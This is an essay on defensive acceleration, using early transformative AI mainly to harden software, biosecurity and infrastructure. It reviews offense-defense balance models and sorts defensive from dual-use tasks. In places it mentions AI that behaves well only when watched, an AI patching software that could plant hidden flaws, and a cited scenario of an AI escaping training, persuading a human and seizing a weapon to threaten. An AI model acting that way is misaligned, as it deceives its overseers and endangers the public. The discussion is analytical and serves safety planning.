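# Defensive Acceleration as the Main Job of Early Transformative AI

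## What defensive acceleration proposes for early advanced AI

Defensive acceleration is the position that developers and governments should use the first very capable AI systems mainly to make the world harder to attack. Most of the proposed work is familiar, such as finding and repairing software flaws, cleaning indoor air so that viruses spread less, detecting outbreaks and intrusions early, and keeping power and communications running when something breaks. Security engineers call much of this hardening, which means changing a target so that attacks on it fail or do less harm, without acting against any attacker. The contentious part is the priority the position gives this work over other uses of early systems, including designing their own successors.

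Transformative AI is AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and "early" refers to the first such systems, before much stronger ones follow. Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its principals (the people it acts for) intend, including when nobody checks. Most of the difficulty comes from behavior when nobody checks, because training can remove the bad behavior that overseers see but may also produce a system that behaves badly only when overseers could not stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, calls this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to tell how people will treat you once they have power over you by watching how they act without it.

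Nobody can yet certify that an AI system is aligned in general, so it is more useful to ask what a given system can safely do. The alignment bar for a job is the minimum alignment a system needs before anyone gives it that job. The bar is fairly low for suggesting a software repair that an engineer then tests, and very high for holding standing authority to shut down other people's computers. Defensive acceleration depends on much protective work having a relatively low bar.

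### From differential development to d/acc

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. The order of arrival matters more than the overall pace. For example, a fast vaccine platform is far more useful if it exists a year before amateurs can design pathogens than a year after.

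Two decades later Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, turned this principle into advice for whoever is about to build very powerful AI. He compares developers to runners crossing a minefield where a single mine can endanger them all. A developer who rushes may set off a catastrophe, but waiting may let a less careful rival set one off. His advice includes work on alignment, deals to avoid racing, and worldwide monitoring of dangerous projects. It also includes what he calls defensive deployment, which means releasing a system only when it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but then releasing it urgently, because safe and capable AI in wide use limits the damage that other people's systems can do. If thousands of organizations already use AI to find and patch security holes, a dangerous system of similar ability has fewer holes to exploit. A misaligned system that must compete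 with equally able safe ones also has more trouble making money or gaining allies.

In this version, safety comes first and defense follows. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the plan might fail because of the offense-defense balance, which is the amount of resources a defender needs to stop an attacker with a given amount. If dangerous systems would do catastrophic damage even when safe systems had several times their resources, he thought governments might have to suppress dangerous projects outright.

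The name came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants technology of nearly every kind to advance faster. He shared much of its enthusiasm and gave pages to the costs of delay. His disagreement was about direction, since he did not think that the pursuit of profit would find the protective technologies unaided. He called his alternative d/acc, and let the "d" stand for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential at once, crediting the older idea of differential development. He divided defense into four areas:

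- physical defense on a large scale, above all infrastructure that survives the loss of long supply chains;
- biological defense, such as air filtering, rapid tests and vaccines;
- cyber defense, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is;
- "info defense", against deception and manipulation, where they often cannot.

Part of the case for defensive acceleration is political. Buterin argued that places that are easy to defend can be governed more loosely. His example was Switzerland, where the cantons hold power and mountains provide some of the protection that would otherwise require a strong central state. If software were secure by default, there would be less reason to invade people's privacy to catch every hacker, and faster vaccines would reduce the need for compulsion in a pandemic.

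Buterin's historical evidence is weaker than the political argument. He pointed out that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, if people make an effort, and cited city smog and the ozone layer. Those harms built up over years, in public view, and left time to respond. An engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control might not leave that time, so the examples support the claim that deliberate effort works but give little evidence about whether it works fast enough.

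The essay still found readers on both sides of a bitter argument. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, remarked to Buterin that Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI doom had both shared it approvingly. Buterin explained that he took seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that the remedy might be an inescapable world government. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at around 8 or 9 percent.

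### What goes wrong when a condition is dropped

In January 2025, *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) defined the idea more tightly as building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. Buterin explained the three conditions, decentralized, defensive and accelerating, by considering the idea without each one in turn.

Without the defensive condition, defensive acceleration is e/acc (effective accelerationism) with many players. This may prevent dictatorship by one particular group, but attacking stays easy, so there is a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. Spreading AI widely also does not, by itself, keep humans as a whole from losing power to AI systems.

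Without decentralization, defensive acceleration would seek safety through central control. Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He cited Covid, arguing that government-funded research may have started the pandemic (a contested claim, which he hedged) and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. He also treated centralization as a matter of degree, so a vaccine maker that resists outside scrutiny has a mild form of the same fault. His readers seem to share his distrust of central control. In polls on three platforms, he asked whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years, and they chose delay whichever monopolist he named. However, people who answer his polls are not a representative sample of the public.

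The third possible omission is acceleration, which would mean trying to slow everything down. That gives up large benefits, and Buterin thinks it is also unstable, because whoever finds the most plausible way to cheat gets ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a while and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

Decentralization is the condition that most constrains someone directing a program. Trusted access, the practice of releasing a dangerous capability first, or only, to vetted defenders, is defensive and may well be fast, but whoever does the vetting gains power over everyone without access. Buterin wanted protection that works without assuming "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge. A company that decides which hospitals and banks get its best tools still needs the trust he hoped to make unnecessary.

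### The other versions

Others soon used the label without all of its original conditions. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator whose cofounder Matt Clifford co-led the first AI Safety Summit, launched a program for "def/acc" companies. According to 80,000 Hours, founders received a stipend for 12 weeks, the incubator took an option to invest $250,000, and the company then spent another 12 weeks preparing to raise money from investors. These terms favor defensive products that somebody will pay for, but don't require the product to be open or to spread power. Buterin, by contrast, regretted that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary, because closed work loses public trust, and Balvi, a fund he is involved with, has insisted on open source.

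Companies and governments more often talk about resilience, meaning a society's or system's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Resilience work overlaps heavily with Buterin's list (both can include air filters, for example), and he uses the word himself for physical infrastructure. But the term doesn't imply anything about who should hold power. A national agency that monitored every network from one control room could call its work resilience, and Buterin would count it as the centralized failure he warned about.

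Buterin's emphasis shifted again in 2026. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom or agency. They also cover the danger of relying too much on automated systems and the value of continuing to learn and think for oneself. This extends the decentralized condition from institutions to the individual user. A defensive AI that nobody controls centrally would meet the 2025 definition, but it would not meet this extended condition if its users could no longer judge what it does.

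Buterin's essays treat AI as one of many tools for building protective technology, but they do not say what the first transformative systems should work on. The research organization Forethought came closer to addressing that question. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes its agenda as def/acc specialized to AI, with the aim narrowed from defending society broadly to preventing existential catastrophe.

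### The argument in five steps

None of these authors makes the whole case for defense as the main job of early transformative AI, but their claims combine into a five-step argument. A program director can test each step in a particular decision. The first two steps are meant to show that protection is necessary, and the next two that it is possible. Only the last gives a reason to put protection before other uses, so someone could reject that step and still want a large defensive program.

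1. Dangerous capabilities will spread. Buterin's rule of thumb is that whatever a supercomputer can do at one date, a laptop can probably do five years later. He offers no derivation, but he does point to DeepSeek v3, a model near the state of the art which cost only about $6 million to train, when a proposed California law had set its threshold at $100 million. The interval matters more than the principle, because it is the time available for building protection. Estimating whether defense can keep up with attack tests this step, and the estimate changes a great deal if the five years are really two.

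2. Stopping every user is not feasible. Forethought gives the reason: progress is unilateral, so once anyone makes a breakthrough it exists, and if some investors stay away others may fill the gap. Speeding up protection benefits from the same fact, since a team can simply start, and few people will object. This shows that blocking everyone forever is unrealistic, which is a weaker conclusion than that slowing down is useless. Forethought keeps some slowing of risky developments in its portfolio, and Buterin would accept legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary cut in worldwide computing power. The step faces its test in the decision on how far to rely on defense and how far on slowing AI. It would also fail if one actor could carry out a pivotal act, a single drastic action that permanently prevents others from building catastrophic AI.

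3. Protection can be built ahead. Some defenses work before anyone knows who will attack or how. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. Precautions would have to cut transmission by more than two-thirds to make the outbreak shrink. If air filtering has already halved transmission, they need to cut the remainder by only a little over one-third. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends this way, with 60 percent of people following simple advice, though that is a story and not a forecast. Whether real defenses behave like the filter is a matter for the separate decisions on software, disease and infrastructure. Sorting defensive tasks from dual-use ones, which serve both protection and attack, tests it too, because a protective project that also teaches attackers may not leave the world any safer.

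4. Early AI makes protective work cheap. In January 2025 Buterin could already say that writing software had become much easier within two years. Cheap labor helps attackers as well, so the step needs something more: defenders must get the tools first, or have more use for them. Forethought adds a caution about wasted effort. Markets may fund the same work anyway, and better AI may later reproduce it for almost nothing. An early push is worth most when it lands at a crucial moment, when customers will not pay for it, or when the work includes human input or biological experiments that AI cannot hurry. Getting defensive tools to defenders before attackers is the decision that tests this.

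5. Protective work needs less trust than the alternatives. Early systems might instead align their own successors, police a worldwide halt, or carry out a pivotal act, and in those jobs an AI working secretly against its principals could do harm that nobody can undo. A software patch or a filter design is a product which other people can inspect before relying on it. The founding texts support this step least, since Karnofsky wanted confidence in a system's safety before defensive deployment began. Inspection also has limits. An AI that repairs software everywhere is well placed to plant a subtle flaw everywhere, and defenses that share a flaw can fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Setting the alignment bar for each job tests the step. So does writing limits on the mandate, because the case for low trust covers work inside an authorized scope (the systems and actions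 that the AI has permission to touch or take). It does not cover pre-emption, which means acting against a possible attacker before any attack has happened.

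## Estimating whether defense can keep up with attack

Whether early AI can make the world safer depends partly on the offense-defense balance, the cost of defending relative to attacking. Suppose a hospital has to spend a hundred dollars to cancel each dollar that a ransomware gang spends. The hospital loses unless it can spend a hundred times as much as the gang, and giving both of them the same AI tools doesn't solve this problem. If canceling each dollar takes only ten cents, the hospital can stay safe by spending a tenth as much as the gang.

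The offense-defense balance is a concept from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1. Hacking and disease involve degrees of success and a good deal of luck, so Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a more general function, F(A, D). It gives the attacker's expected success, in whatever unit suits the threat, when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. An analyst can then fix a level of success and find the spending ratio at which the attacker reaches it, or fix the ratio and find the success.

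Either number holds only for one objective, one form of attack and one set of actors. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, collects 44 ways in which AI might affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. It also doubts that asking which side is ahead is useful, since CSET would want to push the balance toward defense in either case. That is reasonable advice about which way to push, but someone dividing a budget between cybersecurity and protection against disease still has to know where defense can win.

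For one threat, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Name the attacker and the harm, for example a criminal gang that wants to encrypt a hospital's records.
2. List the points where the attack could get in, and ask whether the defender could ever cover all of them.
3. Estimate the attacker's chance of success at a point the defender has covered, and at one the defender has missed.
4. Combine these into a chance of harm, then repeat the calculation with much larger budgets on both sides.

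People often skip the fourth step, but it matters most for AI, because making skilled work cheap is like giving everyone a bigger budget.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that doubling both sides' spending often changes the balance between attack and defense, although a ratio such as 3 to 1 seems to imply that it wouldn't. If a country builds a wall along only half of its border, the wall is worth much less than half of a whole one, because the attacker can walk around it. They cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, plausibly in part because of cost.

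Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could repair them do not. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D of them. Since each of the attacker's finds has a (N − D)/N chance of being one the defender missed, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

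Suppose a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender always make equal efforts to find them. If each finds one flaw, the attacker expects to hold 0.9 zero days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. So equal increases in effort help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling.

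For simplicity, the model assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds when they let the two sides' discoveries overlap or let returns to effort diminish. Overlap favors the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day. The assumption that no new flaws appear is harder to drop, and they acknowledge that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones arrive.

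The model implies that attackers and defenders will rarely find the same flaws when both have found only a small part of the total. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI let defenders find nearly all of them. This limits a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who said that looking for flaws does defenders little good because attackers rarely find the same ones. The best data available in 2019 supported him, though not conclusively.

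Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the front. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, but it must outnumber the defenders there by some margin to break through, and only so many troops can usefully fit at one point. In their example, the front has ten points, the attacker needs a 2 to 1 advantage, and at most one unit of troops fits at each point. When each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four, 0.8 does, and with five, nothing gets through because the defender now has half a unit at every point. The model ignores reinforcements and differences in terrain, but Garfinkel and Dafoe say that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't affect the mechanism.

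From these cases they draw four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- full coverage of a point by the defender reduces the attacker's success there to about zero;
- with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully;
- at lower investment, the attacker can find points that the defender has covered poorly;
- the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does real harm if it succeeds at even one.

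Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor hits its missile half the time and both sides fire equal numbers. Five of ten missiles get through, or fifty of a hundred. The defender can't saturate the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. So when both sides spend more, the attacker benefits, however much they already spend. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible there, but far from certain.

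They left attacks with pathogens for future work, so anyone planning biological defense has to apply the conditions themselves. Designing a drug for every possible pathogen seems to fail the saturation condition, since nobody can list all the pathogens that someone might build. Cleaning the air in buildings comes closer, because there are a finite number of buildings and filters can catch a virus that nobody has identified. But it would do nothing about a pathogen that spreads by touch. What defenders choose to cover can matter as much as how much they spend.

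### An illustration with 200 flaws

The zero-day formula gives an average number of usable flaws, while a hospital wants to know the chance that there is at least one. The following numbers are invented to show how that chance behaves. A system has 200 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and defenders fix a share d of them first. A given flaw is then usable by the attacker with probability 0.1 × (1 − d), and the chance that at least one usable flaw is left is

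1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − d))^200

The last column replaces this attacker with one who finds every flaw.

| Share fixed first (d) | Average number left unfixed | Chance of a usable flaw, attacker finds 10% | Chance of a usable flaw, attacker finds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 18% | 87% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 2% | 18% |

Fixing half the flaws takes a great deal of work and makes the hospital hardly any safer. The defender has to fix about 96.5 percent of them to reach even odds of keeping attackers out, and fixing the last 3.5 percent brings as much benefit as all the earlier repairs. A program that measures its progress by the number of flaws repaired could report steady gains for years while the hospital stays about as easy to break into as before.

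The last column shows the effect of a better attacker. Making the attacker ten times as thorough cancels a tenfold cut in the unfixed flaws, so each side can offset the other's gains for a while. But the attacker gains nothing more from thoroughness after finding every flaw, while the defender can keep reducing the number that remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe this saturation.

The illustration leaves out several things, some of which change the answer a lot. One is that defenses can be layered. If a gang has to get through three separate systems to reach the hospital's records, and each has an 18 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that all three have one is about 0.6 percent. At 87 percent per system, it is still about 65 percent, so layers help a defender far more when each layer is good. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Three products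 built on the same faulty library can share a flaw, which is called a common-cause failure and makes them closer to one layer than three.

Detection also helps, but less than one might expect if the attacker can try again. Suppose monitoring stops half of all attempts and the gang faces no consequences for being caught. At d = 0.9, the chance of a successful break-in falls only from 87 to 63 percent. Detection helps much more if it leads to an arrest or lets the hospital close the remaining holes before the next attempt.

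New flaws raise the risk again. If the hospital has fixed 99.9 percent of its old flaws and then installs an update containing ten new ones that no defender has examined, its risk jumps from 2 percent to about 66 percent. A gang may also not care which hospital it hits. If it tries a hundred hospitals at 2 percent each, and their flaws are unrelated, it has about an 86 percent chance of getting into at least one. If all hundred run identical software, the chance is only 2 percent, but an attack that works on one hospital works on all of them.

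### Old systems and small budgets

A software vendor's repair protects a hospital only after someone installs it on the hospital's machines, so the hospital's risk depends on the share of flaws fixed there. If vendors fix 99 percent of the flaws in the illustration but the hospital has installed only nine in ten of those repairs, its risk is 89 percent instead of 18 percent. Even 89 percent is optimistic, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

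Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most companies are "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, staff their security teams poorly and install security updates late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

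Two attacks in 2017 exploited flaws for which repairs already existed. WannaCry, a self-spreading piece of ransomware, hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, about two months after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw it used. At Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency, staff installed a critical repair on most systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in two months later, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither in time.

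Most companies with similar habits have escaped. Murphy and Stone argue that this is because skilled attackers are scarce, and a small firm with little worth stealing isn't worth their time. AI threatens this protection because it lowers the cost of each extra attack. It also shortens the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on those who haven't installed it. One of them reports exploiting several serious flaws within hours, using a 2024 model and little more than public information.

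Defenders get AI tools as well, but Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge organizations will benefit quickly. These organizations are not held up by a lack of fixes, since Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software, reports that vendors fix about 97 percent of its findings before its deadline for publishing them. AI could keep the inventory that Equifax lacked, but every company's systems are different, and fitting a tool to them takes money and staff. AI review makes new code safer, but most of the code now running is old. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the growing cost of running the most capable models among the reasons AI may help attackers more than defenders. That cost is higher for a defender who must check everything.

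This qualifies the result on scaling, which assumes that the defender's investment rises along with the attacker's. If the defender's effort stays near zero, every flaw the attacker finds is usable, however far AI advances. Murphy and Stone's evidence is partly surveys and famous failures, and their surge of attacks was a forecast, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their point about incentives is stronger. Customers bear much of the cost of a breach, so a company that ignores this cost may be making a sensible business decision. A defensive program that finds flaws faster but leaves companies to install the repairs when they get around to it would mostly help the organizations that were already safest.

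### What the board game Hex can and cannot tell us

There is little direct evidence on how large an AI advantage one side needs over another. In 2021 Andy Jones measured this in a very simple contest, the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained agents of different sizes and found that an agent needs about twice its opponent's compute (computing power) to win two games in three, as long as both are in the range where extra compute still improves play.

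Jones pointed out that a simple model gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute draws two of every three numbers, so it wins two times in three. A player with nine times the compute wins 90 percent of the time, and winning 99 percent of the time takes 99 times the compute.

If this held for defending a society, many safe AI systems with most of the world's compute would usually beat one dangerous system. But a defender with five times the attacker's compute would still lose one contest in six, and a single loss could be catastrophic. This makes Karnofsky's worry that several times the resources might not be enough look reasonable.

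The comparison with Hex may well not hold, for reasons that don't all favor the same side. Hex players share a board, see everything and have the same kind of goal, whereas a real attacker chooses the time and place and may need to succeed only once. Attackers and defenders may also be solving problems of different difficulty. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defense can also depend on installing software updates and manufacturing vaccines, which compute can't do.

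Unlike Hex players, who can't redesign the board before the game starts, defenders can choose what software to run and rebuild it to their advantage. In the random-number model, doubling both sides' resources never changes the odds, but a defender with a finite list of holes can improve its odds as both sides' resources grow, by closing all of them.

### Estimates across domains, and the claim that one loss is enough

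*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a study posted to online forums in July 2025, is the most direct attempt to rate the balance between attack and defense for several threats at once. It concerns a world with several very capable AI systems, some of which are hostile or out of control while others defend. Its ratings are as follows.

| Domain | Estimated balance in 2025 | What could change the estimate |
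|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favors offense | How fast people can create pathogens compared with detecting them |
| Cyber | Moderately favors offense | Whether software verification scales, and how fast defenders adopt it |
| Information, at scale | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Whether truth tends to prevail |
| Information, one person | Unclear, depends on context | Whether defensive AI can counter tailored persuasion |
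| Physical defense | Depends on context | Sensor coverage, speed of procurement, new weapons |
| Economic niches | Uncertain | How much of the economy a hostile AI needs |

"Economic niches" refers to the idea that safe AI systems could take the profitable jobs and leave hostile systems fewer resources. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls its ratings speculative, and they are not measurements. None comes with a spending level or a ratio, so they don't show whether "moderately favors offense" means that defense needs twice the attacker's budget or fifty times as much. Its references are eight online posts and podcasts. The ranking of domains is a reasonable guess, but the column of uncertainties is more useful than the ratings because it shows what someone could find out.

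The study's "single domain theorem" will probably be its most quoted idea. It states that if attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, they defeat the whole defense, however strong it is elsewhere. The study presents this as a limit on the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers together stop what any one of them would let through.

If winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, then a defender who loses that domain loses everything. This is true only because of how it is worded, and it leaves open whether any such domain exists. The paper's own example suggests that such domains are rarer than they sound. In it, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. The attack requires success in computer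 security, persuasion and the physical control of weapons, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one step. The paper accepts that interrupting the sequence would save the defense. If each of the four steps from escape to threat had a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack would work about 6 percent of the time.

But the attacker may have more than one chain to try. With twenty separate chains, each with that 6 percent chance, at least one succeeds about 72 percent of the time. The theorem is therefore more useful when applied to routes rather than domains. A defense is roughly as good as its coverage of all the routes that lead to disaster. A program that greatly improves the security of computer networks but does nothing to improve biological defenses may change the total risk very little.

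Whether a route leads to disaster also depends on what happens after the attack. An engineered pandemic would be terrible, but it would be much less likely to end in a takeover if people had protective equipment and water, power and government kept working. Strengthening one domain can therefore make a loss in another survivable. This is a reason to spread effort across domains and to give extra weight to whatever helps a society recover from many kinds of attack.

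### What nobody has measured

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many questions remain open about how to steer the balance between attack and defense toward safety. It notes that building AI for defense may also speed up attack, which can shift the balance unpredictably. For example, both attackers and defenders can use software that finds flaws. In biology, the report cites one study suggesting that attackers have the advantage now and that AI may increase it. Policymakers, investors and researchers are left to judge, project by project, whether a defensive tool would do more good than harm.

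Anyone making that judgment has few numbers to work with. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the factors that ought to matter, such as how widely available a capability is and how easily people can adapt it, but leaves measuring them to future research. Some of the missing numbers look obtainable, at least in cyber defense. A program could record how long organizations take to install a patch and how many new flaws each software release brings. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested also measuring how often different automated tools find the same flaws. If attackers' and defenders' tools mostly find the same ones, defenders who search first will fix many of the flaws attackers could have used, and the attackers' early advantage in the model shrinks.

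## Telling defensive tasks from dual-use ones

Anyone who funds protective work needs to know which projects would also help an attacker. Military planners faced this problem long before AI. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. He was studying the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbors feel threatened and arm in response, and everyone ends up less safe. The dilemma arises because a state can use the same army to defend its own border or invade a neighbor. If it could buy protection that was useless for attack, its neighbors would have much less reason to respond.

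Jervis expected three benefits wherever states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Peaceful states could recognize each other by what they buy. They would get some warning of aggression, because an aggressor would first have to acquire offensive weapons. They could also agree to ban those weapons.

Much of this carries over to AI. A government that uses AI to rewrite its hospitals' software in a safer form gives its rivals little to fear. But when a government runs a huge search for flaws in widely used software, outsiders can't tell whether it plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. The benefit of warning carries over less well. Jervis assumed that a state can't easily hide what it is buying and needs time to buy it, but a program that runs inside a data center is easy to hide and quick to start.

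Telling defensive tasks from dual-use ones is useful even where attackers have the advantage, as they may in biology. Jervis thought aggression would still be possible in such a world, but that peaceful states could protect themselves without alarming anyone. But he also thought that if the attacker's advantage is large enough, even a peaceful state may find defense too expensive and buy offensive weapons instead. So a program director has to estimate the offense-defense balance as well as sort the tasks.

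Jervis considered a weapon purely defensive if it could keep others out without being able to enter their land. Forts, fixed guns and warning systems pass this test. So does the railway gauge Russia chose, which was wider than its neighbors' and complicated any invader's supplies. Anything that moves is harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles look defensive because they have to wait for aircraft to come to them.

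### Sorting technologies by their effect on a risk

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, extended this kind of sorting from weapons to technology in general. Building on Bostrom's principle, they name three kinds of technology worth advancing, and they kept this scheme in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). One of them, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains the three kinds:

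- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Permissive action links, for example, are locks that make it harder to misuse a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it does, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

These categories give a program more options. For example, some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals as a cheap way to stop diseases at their source, but a virus designed to spread is an obvious hazard. The program could instead fund a vaccine that does the same job without a virus, make the engineered changes impossible to inherit, or improve outbreak detection. Sandberg warns that safety features added late often do little. The American military resented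 the locks on nuclear weapons, installed them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

However, the categories describe a technology's effect on one particular risk, and a technology that reduces one risk can increase another. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, relays the view that a cyberattack is a substitute for war, because a state can use it to pursue its aims with less provocation. Even if that is true, it doesn't make cyberattacks a job for a defensive program.

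### Whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

Much of what AI produces is knowledge, which is easy to copy and hard to take back. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help others protect against misuse. They argue that the answer varies between scientific fields and depends on factors such as whether adequate defenses are possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway.

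A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows how these two factors combine. Suppose researchers find a flaw in widely used software. If they keep quiet, attackers find it independently with probability q, and every user is then vulnerable, so on average a share q of users is at risk. If they publish, attackers certainly learn of the flaw, but a share s of users installs a repair in time. Publishing is better when

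1 − s < q

If attackers would have found a software flaw on their own 30 percent of the time, and 90 percent of users install the repair promptly, publishing the flaw cuts the expected share of users at risk from 30 percent to 10 percent. If only half of users install it promptly, publishing raises that share to 50 percent. When a mutation makes a virus more dangerous and no vaccine is available, almost no one can be protected, so publishing the mutation does harm unless attackers were almost certain to find it themselves.

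The researchers can do better than publishing at once or keeping quiet by telling the software's vendor first and publishing when a repair is ready, which raises s. Whether the same finding helps or harms depends on who learns it and when.

### Five questions to ask about a task

Jervis's work, the question about publication and Buterin's worry about central power suggest five questions that a director can put to any proposed task.

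1. Does the output protect without acting on anyone else? This is Jervis's test for a fort. A filter cleans the air in one room. A tool that shuts down an attacker's server reaches into somebody else's computer, which may belong to a clinic that the attacker hijacked.

2. Does an attacker gain from holding it? What counts is the gain over what the attacker could get anyway. Criminals can wear bulletproof vests too, as Jervis pointed out, but a better vest adds little to what a gang can do. The gain can also be indirect, as it was with Egypt's air defenses.

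3. Does the work create a dangerous intermediate product, such as a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in) or an enhanced pathogen? Sometimes the final product is harmless and the steps toward it are not. Jervis gave a military example. A country that wants to know whether its missile submarines are safe has to study how to find submarines, and this also teaches it to hunt its rivals'.

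4. Does it still protect once everyone has it? The director should imagine that the design leaks tomorrow. A vaccine would work as well as before, but a secret rule for spotting intruders might fail as soon as intruders could read it.

5. Could its owner turn it on the people it protects? A fort's guns point outward, so Jervis had little reason to ask this. A system that reads all of a country's network traffic to catch hackers can also be used by its owner to watch journalists.

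A task can still go ahead after a bad answer, with a remedy that depends on the question. A tool that acts on other people's systems needs legal authority and a narrow authorized scope. If an attacker would gain from having the tool, the program has to control who holds it and protect it from theft. If the work creates something dangerous along the way, the team should look for a method that doesn't and, if there is none, contain the dangerous product and destroy it afterward. If a tool protects people only while it is secret, the director needs a plan for when the secret gets out. If the owner could abuse the tool, the people it protects need a way to inspect or refuse it.

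These remedies can conflict, because restricting a tool to trusted holders also concentrates power. This is a particular problem for network monitoring, where detection rules work better when few people know them, but the public can hold the operator accountable only if someone outside the operator's organization knows them too.

The AI system that does the work needs the same scrutiny as its output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. A team might use such a model only to design air filters, but an attacker who stole it could try to use it to build weapons.

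### Eleven tasks sorted

The memory-safe rewrites in the table replace old code with code in programming languages that rule out a common class of flaws. Quantum-safe encryption is meant to withstand future quantum computers, which Sandberg expects to break nearly all current encryption. DNA-order screening checks orders sent to DNA manufacturers, so that nobody can simply buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Pathogen prediction identifies which mutations would make a virus spread faster or escape vaccines. AI-agent detection identifies when an AI agent, rather than a person, is active on a network.

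The answers are judgments about the usual form of each task, and an expert might reasonably change several of them.

| Task | Protects without acting on others? | Attacker gains from it? | Dangerous intermediate product? | Still protects if everyone has it? | Owner could turn it on the protected? | Sensible terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filtration | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes | No | Open to all |
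| Memory-safe rewrites | Yes | Hardly | Sometimes, a list of old flaws | Yes | Only by hiding a flaw | Open, with outside review |
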